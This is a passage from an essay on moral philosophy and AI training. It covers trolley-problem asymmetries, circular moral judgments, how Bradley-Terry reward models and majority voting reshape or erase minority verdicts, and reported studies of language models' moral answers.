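The switch and footbridge cases differ in at least two ways. The man on the bridge dies as the means of saving the five, whereas the workman's death is a side effect. Pushing also takes personal force, which Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, define as force that comes from the agent's own muscles and directly affects the victim. They separated its effect from the effects of touching the victim and standing nearby, and found that it mattered only when combined with intention. In one of their comparisons,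 described in *The Psychologist*, students judged an agent less harshly if he knocked the victim off the bridge by accident while trying to reach a switch.

This result counts against the view that the gap is only about intention, because intended harm seemed worse when it involved muscle power. It also counts against the view that people simply recoil from physical violence, since force made no difference when the harm was unintended.

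The order in which people consider the cases also affects their judgments. People who consider the push first tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly, while considering the trolley first has less effect on how they judge the push. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that these effects were about as large in professional philosophers as in other people. The order even influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is a problem for a method that uses principles to check judgments. In a second study in 2015, neither expertise on the question nor time to reflect reduced the effects.

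Awad and colleagues showed their cases in random order, so order effects can't explain the whole gap in their data. But some people in any such dataset would have given different verdicts if they had seen the cases in another order.

### A mistake or a moral distinction?

Joshua Greene and Peter Singer think people judge the two cases differently because of a morally irrelevant feature. *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (Greene, 2009) defends the theory that automatic emotional responses drive typical deontological judgments, such as the judgment that pushing is wrong. People may then invent reasons for these judgments. In an experiment that Greene describes elsewhere, people chose between several identical items and tended to prefer those on the right, but they explained their choice by pointing to features of the items.

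Singer adds that humans evolved a strong aversion to shoving someone to his death, but none to throwing a switch, because our ancestors could harm each other only at close range. He thinks it makes no moral difference how long a method of killing has been available. On this view, the judgment against pushing is a systematic error, and a person who corrected it would accept both pushing the man and throwing the switch.

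An evolved reaction can still be correct, so Singer also needs the premise that the cases don't differ in any morally relevant way. Most people would agree that muscle power is irrelevant in itself, but the experiments on personal force suggest that people also respond to intention, and whether intention matters is the point in dispute. Not everyone who accepts the push does so out of concern for the five. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, cites evidence that accepting it may be associated with egocentric or even antisocial attitudes.

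The traditional defence of the gap is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee even when it would be wrong to intend that harm, either as their goal or as a means to it. Foot explains the difference by imagining that the workman finds a foothold at the side of the tunnel and survives. The driver wouldn't then get out and kill him with a crowbar, but the judge needs his victim dead. David Edmonds defends turning the trolley in a similar way in the New Statesman (2025). The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that people apply such distinctions without being able to state them, much as they follow the grammar of their native language.

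The loop case is hard for this defence. If the workman vanished, the bystander could no longer save the five, so he needs the workman just as he would need the man on the bridge. Yet Thomson couldn't believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference. In 1985 she proposed that the bystander may make an existing threat fall on fewer people, as long as the means of doing so don't themselves violate anyone's rights. Moving a trolley onto another track doesn't violate anyone's rights, but shoving a man off a bridge violates his, even if he lands unhurt.

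Kamm (2013) argues in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that double effect also permits too much. Suppose someone can stop the trolley only by setting off a bomb, and a fragment will kill a bystander. The death would be a side effect, but Kamm thinks setting off the bomb is wrong. She says the same about sending a second trolley to knock the first off course if the second will run someone over on the way.

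Kamm's own proposal depends on how the five become safe. When the trolley turns away, their being safe in these circumstances simply consists in its moving away, so the movement isn't a cause of their safety. The same movement then kills the workman. With the bomb or the second trolley, what kills the bystander is only a cause of the five becoming safe. Kamm's proposal also seems to permit saving the five by rotating a giant turntable they are sitting on, even if their arrival on the safe side starts a rockslide that kills someone.

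This principle fits more of Kamm's verdicts than double effect does, but it takes longer to state and its moral importance is less obvious. Kamm expects any such principle to need changes as people think of more cases. Agreement across 42 countries doesn't show whether Kamm or Singer is right, because a shared emotional reflex and a shared grasp of a moral distinction would both produce it.

### Correcting the other verdict

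In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley either. As Kamm recounts the argument, Thomson added a third option, in which the bystander can turn the trolley onto himself. He doesn't have to give up his life for the five, but if he isn't willing to, he can't decently make the workman give up his. Thomson thought this still holds when the bystander can't sacrifice himself, and added that the workman hasn't agreed to die and doesn't have to.

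Thomson still allowed the driver to turn the trolley, because he would otherwise kill the five, while a bystander who did nothing would only let them die. She thought people wrongly approve of the bystander turning it because that seems a less drastic assault than pushing a man.

Singer and the later Thomson both attribute the gap to the way the killing happens, which they think distorts people's judgment. But Singer would correct the verdict on the push, while Thomson would correct the verdict on the switch. Either correction makes the two verdicts consistent. The formal model of reflective equilibrium made Thomson's correction in the earlier example.

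Kamm rejects Thomson's argument. She thinks someone may shield the five knowing that the trolley will bounce off the shield and hit another person, even if he wouldn't when it would bounce towards him instead. She also objects that Thomson's reasoning would let the driver topple a man off a bridge, since the driver would otherwise kill five. Shaver, in *Character and the Trolley*, points out that doing nothing lets five people die, which most people think is worse than killing one person without his consent.

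### When a distinction pays for itself

A learner has no access to these arguments unless its data include them. Suppose it sees only verdicts, half about the switch and half about the push, and that people accept the switch 80% of the time and the push 50% of the time. If the learner's probability matches the true rate p, the cross-entropy loss described earlier is, in bits per verdict,

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

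If the learner treats the cases alike, it uses the pooled rate of 65% for both. If it separates them, it uses a rate for each:

One rate: H(0.65) = 0.934 bits per verdict

Two rates: ½·H(0.80) + ½·H(0.50) = ½·(0.722 + 1) = 0.861 bits per verdict

Separating the cases saves about 0.073 bits per verdict, but it makes the model longer. The learner has to state which feature divides the cases, and picking one feature out of about a thousand takes 10 bits. It also has to state a second rate. By a standard approximation, a rate estimated from N verdicts takes ½·log₂ N bits, because extra digits would be more precise than the data justify. The distinction therefore shortens the total description when

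0.073·N > 10 + ½·log₂ N

With 190 verdicts, the distinction would save 13.9 bits and add 13.8, so this is roughly the point at which the learner would start to keep it. With 100 verdicts it would save 7 bits and add 13, so the learner would drop it. With 1,000 it would save 73 bits and add 15.

The threshold rises if the distinction is harder to state or the penalty on complexity is stronger. If the learner needed 200 bits to describe the feature, it would keep the distinction only after about 2,800 verdicts. If it counted every bit of the model ten times, it would keep a 10-bit feature only after about 2,100. All these numbers are small compared with the datasets used to train moral models, so a compact learner with plenty of trolley verdicts will keep the distinction, whether or not it is justified.

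When pressure towards a simple rule does make a learner drop the distinction between the two cases, which verdict changes depends on who was sampled. A pooled acceptance rate of 65% makes "accept" the top answer for both cases, which is Singer's position. But if people accept the switch 65% of the time and the push 27% of the time, as in the 2026 sample, the pooled rate is 46%, and the top answer for both cases is "reject", which is Thomson's later position.

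### Which difference would it learn?

You can't tell which feature matters from verdicts on the switch and the push alone, because intention, personal force and the word "push" all separate the two cases equally well. The loop case helps distinguish intention from personal force, since the workman's death is a means but involves no personal force. However, Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to say whether his death is intended. The table uses their average rates and assumes equal numbers of verdicts on the three cases.

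| What the learner distinguishes | Acceptance rates it uses | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% for all | 0.904 |
| Death as a means | 81% for the switch, 61.5% for the loop and push | 0.875 |
| Personal force | 76.5% for the switch and loop, 51% for the push | 0.858 |
| Each case | 81%, 72% and 51% | 0.852 |

If each feature takes 10 bits to state, a learner limited to one feature should choose personal force, which hardly anyone defends as morally important in itself. Including it saves more bits than it takes to state after about 300 verdicts. Adding the distinction between means and side effects, which gives the loop case its own rate, produces a net saving only after about 2,900. With a moderate amount of data, the learner would therefore keep the part of the gap that looks most like a mistake and drop the part that double effect is meant to explain.

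That conclusion depends on calling the feature "personal force". Thomson's 1985 account also groups the switch with the loop and separates both from the push, because only the push violates a right before the trolley hits anyone. The two descriptions fit these data equally well and differ only on other cases. Kamm, for example, imagines a button that makes a machine topple the man off the bridge. A learner that avoids personal force would treat this like the switch, while one that respects the man's rights would treat it like the push.

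### What language models do with the pair

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five language models from 2025 and 2026 about the three cases, and took each model's majority answer from three tries per case. These are their verdicts without extended reasoning.

| Model | Switch | Loop | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
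| GPT-5.5 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Four of the five models judged the switch and the push differently, as people do. Claude's and GPT-5.5's judgments fit a rule about using people as means, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's fit a rule about force or rights. Only Gemini treated all three cases alike. The four models that rejected the push labeled their reasoning deontological, although all five had labeled their reasoning about the switch utilitarian.

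These patterns come from one version of each case and three answers per model, which is too little to show that any model follows a general rule. Madur also warns that the models have almost certainly read about the classic cases during training. GPT-5.5 compared the switch case with "other trolley variants" when explaining its verdict, so it may have been repeating a standard philosophical answer.

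Himmelreich tested four older OpenAI models more thoroughly, with 100 requests for each wording. When the prompt described the case in full and asked "Should I pull the lever?", all four said yes at least 94% of the time. On the matching question about pushing, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never said yes. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, said yes 71% and 43% of the time, and o3 refused to answer another 30% of the time.

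GPT-4o's gap between the two cases is 100 percentage points, while the human gap is 30 to 40. A model trained only to match people's answers would reproduce the human gap. Later training that rewards definite answers could have pushed GPT-4o's answers to the extremes, but Himmelreich's experiment doesn't test this.

The gap can also disappear when the wording changes. When asked whether it was "morally permissible" to push the man, GPT-4o-mini said yes 92% of the time, almost as often as it did in the switch case. These answers may not reflect a moral judgment, because the model kept answering "yes" in the switch case even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

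By contrast, when the prompt only named the trolley problem and asked for advice, GPT-4o answered yes to the switch just 14% of the time, mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer. The same prompt had produced 30% yes answers nine days earlier. Anyone who counted these non-answers as moral objections would wrongly conclude that the model had almost closed the gap between the two cases by rejecting both acts.

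## Should circular moral judgments be forced into a ranking?

Moral judgments can form a cycle even when no two of them contradict each other. Suppose the kidney volunteer compares three patients in pairs and always chooses the one who is ahead on more of three features.

| Patient | Decades gained | Dependent children | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

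She chooses A over B (more decades, longer wait), B over C (more decades, more children) and C over A (more children, longer wait). Her choices violate transitivity, which requires that whatever is better than B is also better than everything B is better than. Since she puts A above B and B above C, she would have to put A above C too.

Any ranking of the three patients contradicts at least one of her verdicts. But a preference for short descriptions wouldn't make a learner change any of them, because her rule is very short and predicts all three. A learner changes a verdict to remove the circle only if its design requires a ranking or treats a circle as a contradiction. The change is a correction only if circular verdicts must contain a mistake.

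### From torture to mosquito bites

The volunteer could give up her rule without much regret. In 1993 Stuart Rachels devised a harder kind of circle, now known as a spectrum argument, in which every verdict seems obvious. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, builds one from two questions that he has put to thousands of people. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. Temkin estimates that over 95% of people choose the shorter pain. The second is a choice between two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, and the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that over 95% choose the extra monthly bite, however long the lives last.

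Suppose we start with the two years of torture and repeatedly make the pain slightly milder but much longer. According to the answers to the first question, every step makes the life worse. Eventually the pain is no worse than one extra bite a month over an enormously long life. If "better than" is transitive, the life with the torture is better than the life with the extra bite, which most people find absurd.

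Temkin once concluded that transitivity is false. He now thinks spectrum arguments show only that transitivity and the views behind the two answers can't all be true. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who reaches to save each one as it falls. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium would be in the same position if she were about equally confident of all three claims.

The huge numbers in these arguments are a reason for caution. If each step makes the pain 10% milder and doubles its length, 66 steps reduce it to about a thousandth of its original intensity. By then it lasts about 10²⁰ years, or ten billion times the age of the universe. Temkin replies that the problem also arises when many people suffer at the same time. This version doesn't require anyone to live that long, but it still involves huge numbers.

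### The case for a ranking

John Broome holds that "better than" is transitive by definition. Michael Huemer agrees. On his view, "x is better than y" means that x has more goodness than y, and how much goodness a thing has depends on that thing alone. "Better than" is then transitive for the same reason that "taller than" is.

Temkin accepts that people can use the words this way, but he thinks another sense matters more for choice. In that sense, A is better than B if there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to comparing the two. Whether betterness in this sense is transitive depends on what the reasons are, so a definition can't settle it.

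Some comparatives are circular. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, discuss one from probability theory, "stochastically greater than". Take three dice, each with three equally likely numbers: 2, 4 and 9 on the first, 1, 6 and 8 on the second, and 3, 5 and 7 on the third. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Yet all three dice average 5. Broome could reply that goodness is like a die's average, which always gives a ranking or a tie, rather than its chance of beating another die.

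The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose the volunteer has assigned the kidney to A, and each reassignment delays the transplant by an hour. She prefers C to A, so she reassigns it to C. She prefers B to C, so she reassigns it to B. She prefers A to B, so she reassigns it to A. Each reassignment followed her own judgments, but together they only delayed A's transplant by three hours.

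Huemer thinks the most plausible explanation is that at least one of the verdicts was mistaken. But the volunteer could also prevent the loss by looking ahead, or by refusing to reopen a decision once she has made it. The argument shows that she needs some further rule for acting on circular verdicts, but it doesn't show that one of them is false, or which one.

Huemer has another argument that doesn't depend on trading. In a simplified version, someone must suffer every pain in the spectrum, from the torture to the mosquito bites. Now suppose we replace each pain with the next one, and the last with the torture. According to the circular judgments, every replacement is for the worse, yet she ends up with exactly the same pains. Anyone who accepts those judgments has to deny the very plausible principle that replacing every part of a whole with something worse makes the whole worse.

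Huemer also explains why people might misjudge the mosquito bites. On his account, they judge how bad something is by how strongly they recoil from imagining it, and that feeling grows much more slowly than the quantity involved. A billion years of discomfort doesn't feel a thousand times worse than a million. People would therefore underrate mild pains that last extremely long. This explanation partly meets Williamson's demand that anyone who dismisses an intuition should identify the rule of thumb behind it. If Huemer is right, the error is also systematic, so a learner trained on people's verdicts would pick it up.

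Temkin calls the view that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture "admirably consistent", but he rejects it. He thinks people care about how suffering affects a life as well as how much of it there is.

### When the standard changes

Temkin also explains how a circle could be correct. Which features of an outcome matter, and how much, may depend on what it is compared with. Between two similar pains, duration may matter most. Between torture and mosquito bites, it may matter more that the torture ruins two years of a life and the bites barely affect it. If the standard can properly change from one comparison to the next, the verdicts need not form a ranking. They would always form one if an outcome's value depended only on its own features, because each outcome would then have a fixed score.

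In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield denies that "better than" must be intransitive if an option's value depends on what it is compared with. One reason to doubt this inference is that when someone chooses among A, B and C together, each option could have one value relative to that set, which would give a ranking. Judgments about separate pairs would then concern value relative to different sets, so a learned model would need a record of which alternatives were available for each judgment.

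Everyday reasoning often assumes transitivity. In Temkin's example, someone chooses among seven cars by comparing two, discarding the worse one and comparing the better one with the next. Six comparisons are enough to find the best car if "better than" is transitive. If the volunteer did this with her three patients, the patient she considered last would always win.

Some options may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Betterness could then be transitive without ranking every pair of options. If one step in the spectrum were like this, the chain would break before it reached the mosquito bites. But people seem confident about every step.

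Incomparability is more plausible for the three patients. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that experiments usually make people choose one option rather than let them say they have no preference. Someone who settles three such choices by tossing a coin will produce a circle one time in four.

### Do people's moral choices go in circles?

*Transitivity, contextuality and decision making* suggests that theorists required preferences to be transitive because it made the mathematics convenient, not because they had observed it. Transitivity is hard to test because people's answers vary. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser two meeting places to choose from. Two thirds of the time she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop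 over the alumni centre. She always picks the place closer to where she is teaching that day, and she teaches in three different buildings. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the circular pattern appears only when the student pools her choices across days. Pooling answers from people with different values can have the same effect.

Pooling can't explain every circular pattern. A single ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts in a circle, so in any mixture of rankings, the percentages of choices that agree with each verdict add up to at most 200%. The adviser's percentages add up to exactly 200%. Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests based on such limits to 107 sets of data from earlier experiments and found significant violations in only four, about as many as chance would produce.

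However, someone can pass the test without having a ranking. A person who always went in circles, half the time in one direction and half in the other, would choose each option 50% of the time and pass. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this approach, which assumes that people draw at random from a mixture of preferences at each choice, with an alternative.

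Michel Regenwetter and other researchers applied similar tests to moral choices in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025). Each of the 28 participants made choices consistent with having a single ranking and following it at least half the time on every pair. Their choices also fit a mixture of rankings. A stricter model, in which people rarely depart from one ranking, fit poorly.

Outside ethics, some people do seem to have circular preferences. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity even under the recommended statistical test. These violations were much less common when the display helped people assess each option as a whole. The volunteer instead compares patients one feature at a time.

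The largest moral study tests a broader kind of consistency. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war that it is certain to win. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and would save more soldiers than it killed civilians. In one version, sacrificing 4 million civilians would save 6 million soldiers, and people could also choose a compromise. Each person judged 21 versions with different numbers, then judged them again after the researchers changed whether the civilians supported the war or whether the soldiers had volunteered.

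When someone chooses one outcome over another that was available, this shows that the chosen outcome seems at least as right to them. A later choice violates consistency if it reverses that order, directly or through a chain of other choices. Depending on how the war was described, 71–78% of people had no violations, whereas simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61. Most people chose a compromise at least once, and even among them about 60% had no violations. People also gave more weight to civilians' lives when the soldiers had volunteered, and less when the civilians supported the war.

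So people can make consistent moral trade-offs without following a crude rule. But both options involved numbers of lives, which are easier to weigh against each other than loyalty and fairness. Also, some of the perfectly consistent participants always sacrificed as many civilians as possible, and some never sacrificed any.

### Do language models rank wrongs?

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on choices between violations of seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and avoiding physical harm. The researchers described each violation in one sentence and had each model pick the worse act in every pair. They did this for six sets of violations, ranging from more to less severe, and showed each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models.

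In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking. This is far more than expected by chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices fit one. But the model favoured the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only 8 sets, and only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. GPT-5.2's choices fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, the highest share of any model.

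The rankings were also unstable. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. Grok treated deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst act in its set with one order, but as less bad than a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for his rival team with the other.

If a model's choices fit a ranking, that is weak evidence that the model weighs moral values. If the researchers listed the principles in a fixed order, a model that always chose the first act would fit a perfect ranking, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking.

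Averaging made the models look much more orderly. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. These rankings didn't match any of the individual sets. Averaging can also create a circle. The paper gives an example with three options, in which one set of choices ranks them x, y, z and another ranks them y, z, x:

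| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Another set | 20% | 90% | 0% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% |

On average, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

Wasson and colleagues call the neat rankings an illusion, which may be too strong. Suppose a model chooses an act 90% of the time when the act is listed first and 30% when it is listed second. The average of 60% may be a better estimate than either figure of how the model responds to the act itself, because the effect of position cancels out. But averaging over different levels of severity mixes different cases, and the paper doesn't separate the two kinds of averaging. Testing whether the averaged ranking predicts the model's choices about new acts would be a useful check.

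All five models answered without reasoning first, because the researchers took each model's choices from the probabilities of the first word of its answer. Whether reasoning first would make the choices more consistent is an open question.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) reports a test closer to the one in the war study. In each of 161 rounds, 39 models answered the same five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each model had to choose one of 100 combinations of answers, and the available combinations changed between rounds. A model passed if its choices were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choices from the same options.

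Seven models passed, compared with about two expected by chance. The limited options may have forced even a consistent model into some violations. The models date from 2024, so the pass rate is weak evidence about current ones. For the models that passed, Seror estimated ideal answers close to the middle of the scale. A model can be very consistent by staying as neutral as possible on every question.

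### What one score per option does to a circle

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two replies. A common method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each reply a single score r and predicts

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Scores always form a ranking, so the model can't represent circular judgments. Suppose people compare each pair among three options 100 times, with the results shown in the middle column.

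| | People's choices | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 70% |
| B beats C | 60% | 40% |
| C beats A | 60% | 40% |

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting scores reproduce each option's total number of wins. A wins 130 times, C 100 times and B 70 times, so the model ranks A above C above B. This ranking contradicts two of the three majority verdicts. Ranking A above B above C would contradict only one and match 190 of the 300 choices instead of 170.

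The model treats A's big win over B as evidence that A is good and B is bad in general, and this outweighs the two narrow majorities. That would be sensible with only ten comparisons per pair, since a 6–4 split could easily be luck. With thousands of comparisons, the same proportions could not plausibly be luck, but the model's ranking stays the same.

If each option instead beats the next 70% of the time, all three have the same number of wins. The model gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Anyone who looked only at its output would think that people had no preference, even though they had a clear one in each pair.

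In both examples the three percentages add up to 210%, so no mixture of rankings could produce them. A learner that minimised description length could keep the circle in the first example by adding one number to the two that the Bradley-Terry model needs, which would save about 0.14 bits per verdict. If describing the extra feature took 10 bits, as in the trolley example, and stating the number took about 3 more, the total description would be shorter after about 95 verdicts. The ranking therefore comes from the form of the Bradley-Terry model, not from a general preference for short descriptions.

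### Models that can keep the circle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version each option is a point with coordinates x and y, and the log-odds that A beats B are

s(A, B) = x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B

If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time, as in the second example. This kind of model was almost perfectly accurate on the researchers' own test of circular preferences, while Bradley-Terry models did no better than chance.

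Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in this approach. With two coordinates, a wrong can count as worse only than those within half a turn of it in one direction, and wrongs that all lie within that half turn can't form a cycle. The model therefore can't represent three wrongs that form a cycle and a fourth that is worse than all of them. More coordinates help, but for any fixed number there is some cycle to which the model can't add a wrong worse than every member.

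They add a Bradley-Terry score to the circular part. Splitting the first example this way gives A, C and B scores of 0.6, 0 and −0.6, and the circular part adds 1.0 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Together these reproduce all three percentages. On a standard benchmark, the combined model improved accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with one small language model.

A model can represent a circle and still leave open what to do about it. In the first example, the ranking part still puts A first and B last, while the majority verdicts favour C over A. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that avoid choosing a winner. These methods look for a policy that no rival policy would beat more than half the time. The policy can be a lottery over options. In the first example, it picks C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth of the time each. B, which the Bradley-Terry model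 ranks last, has the same chance as A, which it ranks first. In the second example, each option has a one-third chance.

A lottery is a poor way to answer a moral question because users who asked the same thing would get different verdicts at random, though it may be a fair way to allocate a kidney when the patients' claims are equally strong.

It helps to know what caused a circle of judgments before forcing it into a ranking. If the volunteer saw her three verdicts together, she might realise that her rule ignores how far ahead a patient is. Each patient's numbers in her table add up to six, so she might decide that the three have equal claims. A Bradley-Terry model would also give them equal scores, but it would do so even if she had good reasons for all three verdicts.

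## What happens to minority and context-sensitive judgments in one compact model?

Suppose 25% of annotators call a white lie wrong and the other 75% call it acceptable. A network that fits all their answers well gives "wrong" a probability of 25%, so training preserves the minority's judgment. But the trained system may still answer "acceptable" every time someone asks about the lie.

### How a quarter becomes zero

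Some minority judgments can be lost before training starts. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi's developers took the simple majority of three annotators as the correct label. If a quarter of annotators dissent, they will form the majority on about 16% of such panels, and on 5% of panels of nine. A network that fits those labels perfectly will estimate the dissenting share as 16% or 5% instead of 25%.

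A cutoff has a similar effect. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about a summer camp that bans jumping into the pool so that splashes won't ruin the children's art. Thirty-two percent would let one small child jump even though she makes a big splash, but with the cutoff, the only correct answer in the main test of the models is no.

More can disappear when developers train a chatbot to produce replies with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a formula for an idealised version of this step. The trained model's probability for a reply y is proportional to

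π(y)·e^(β·r(y))

where π(y) is the probability the model gave that reply beforehand, r(y) is the reply's score, and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If 75% of annotators prefer the reply "acceptable", its Bradley-Terry score is higher by ln 3, and the training multiplies the odds in its favour by 3^β. The table applies each step separately to the same 25% minority.

| What happens to the annotators' answers | Share left for "wrong" |
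|---|---|
| The network fits every answer | 25% |
| Three annotators vote on each label | 16% |
| Nine annotators vote on each label | 5% |
| Reward training with β = 1 | 10% |
| Reward training with β = 5 | 0.1% |
| The system gives only its likeliest answer | 0% |

Giving only the likeliest answer does the most damage but is the easiest step to undo, because the 25% is still in the model's probabilities. A developer who took a majority vote before training and discarded the individual answers can no longer tell which cases were contested.

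Finished models tend to give the same answers to moral dilemmas. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that models almost always chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and almost always kept it in the doctor dilemma. The result doesn't show which step in building the models causes this agreement.

### Training as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people's answers depend on something the model has no record of, such as who is answering, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to one of the alternatives. With more than two options, reward training therefore doesn't simply favour the majority. The total number of wins that decided the ranking of circular judgments was also a Borda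 count.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is as low as possible, the scores satisfy

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side is the average win rate the model predicts for y. It rises whenever r(y) rises, so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each option.

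Suppose 100 annotators compare three replies to a question about white lies. Seventy rank "always fine" first, "it depends" second and "always wrong" last. The other 30 rank "it depends" first, "always wrong" second and "always fine" last. The middle column shows how many times annotators prefer each reply across all pairs. The last column shows the same count after the developer adds a second wording of "always wrong", with annotators split evenly between the two wordings.

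| Reply | Three replies | One reply reworded and added |
|---|---|---|
| Always fine | 140 | 210 |
| It depends | 130 | 230 |
| Always wrong | 30 | 80 for each wording |

"Always fine" ranks first initially, but "it depends" ranks first after the addition, even though 70% of annotators still prefer "always fine" to it. The extra reply gives "it depends" 100 more wins, because everyone prefers it to "always wrong", but gives "always fine" only 70. Whether a context-sensitive answer ranks first can therefore depend on how many versions of a third answer the developer happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives near-duplicates less weight, but someone still has to decide which replies count as near-duplicates.

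They also explain that the Borda count favours replies that most people find tolerable over replies that some love and others hate. This can protect a minority from an answer it strongly rejects, but it can also make a model's replies bland. If developers instead take a majority vote on each pair of replies before training, the model ranks replies by how many of these majority votes they win. "Always fine" then comes first in both columns. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show in *Differential Voting* that other loss functions correspond to other voting rules, so a developer who picks a loss function also chooses how to settle disagreements.

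None of these rules accounts for how much a question matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on paying for college, and most of its users come from richer families. They would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain 20 units, mentioning it adds 3.2 units per user on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out.

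Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons. They also warn that giving extra weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous. People with strong feelings in a moral dispute may be fanatics, or they may have the most at stake.

A compact scoring function can even contradict a preference that all annotators share. Suppose they all prefer a short apology to none, and none to a ten-page one. If the function can only raise or lower a reply's score in proportion to its length, the best fit lowers it, because the long apology contributes most to the loss. The function then ranks a reply with no apology above one with a short apology, which every annotator would reject. Halpern and colleagues report a general theorem of this kind for scores that are weighted sums of fixed features. The error comes from restricting the form of the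 function, which is also what allows the model to score new replies.

### Rare cases in a small model

A verdict can also look deviant because the case, rather than the person judging it, is unusual. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a learner may have to memorise rare cases to be as accurate as possible. A model has memorised an example if it labels the example correctly after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

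If 10% of moral cases belong to 1,000 rare kinds, each making up one case in 10,000 and each an exception to the general rule, then about 370 of these kinds will appear exactly once in a training set of 10,000 verdicts. A learner that memorises those single examples can judge later cases of the same kinds correctly, making it 3.7 percentage points more accurate than one that dismisses every isolated verdict as a mistake.

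The argument works only if the labels are fairly clean. If annotators mislabel 1% of the 9,000 ordinary cases, there are about 90 errors alongside the 370 real exceptions, so an odd verdict is usually worth keeping. If they mislabel 10%, there are about 900 errors, and most odd verdicts are wrong. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, points out that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare kind. In the kidney studies, people's answers on contested pairs were noisy enough that moral data may be closer to the 10% case.

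Later work has added qualifications. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) shows that a learner also can't tell which kinds are rare enough to ignore safely and which are just common enough to matter. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists low noise among Feldman's assumptions and says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

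In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues compressed trained image networks by removing connections. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the smaller networks did worse on rare kinds of image. Even a large loss on rare kinds can be hard to see in the average. If accuracy falls from 70% to 30% on kinds that make up 1% of cases, that lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

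Compression did the most harm on images that people also found harder to classify, so some of them may not have had a clear correct label. None of these studies tested moral verdicts, but a developer who compresses a moral model should at least check unusual cases separately.

### Features that change sides

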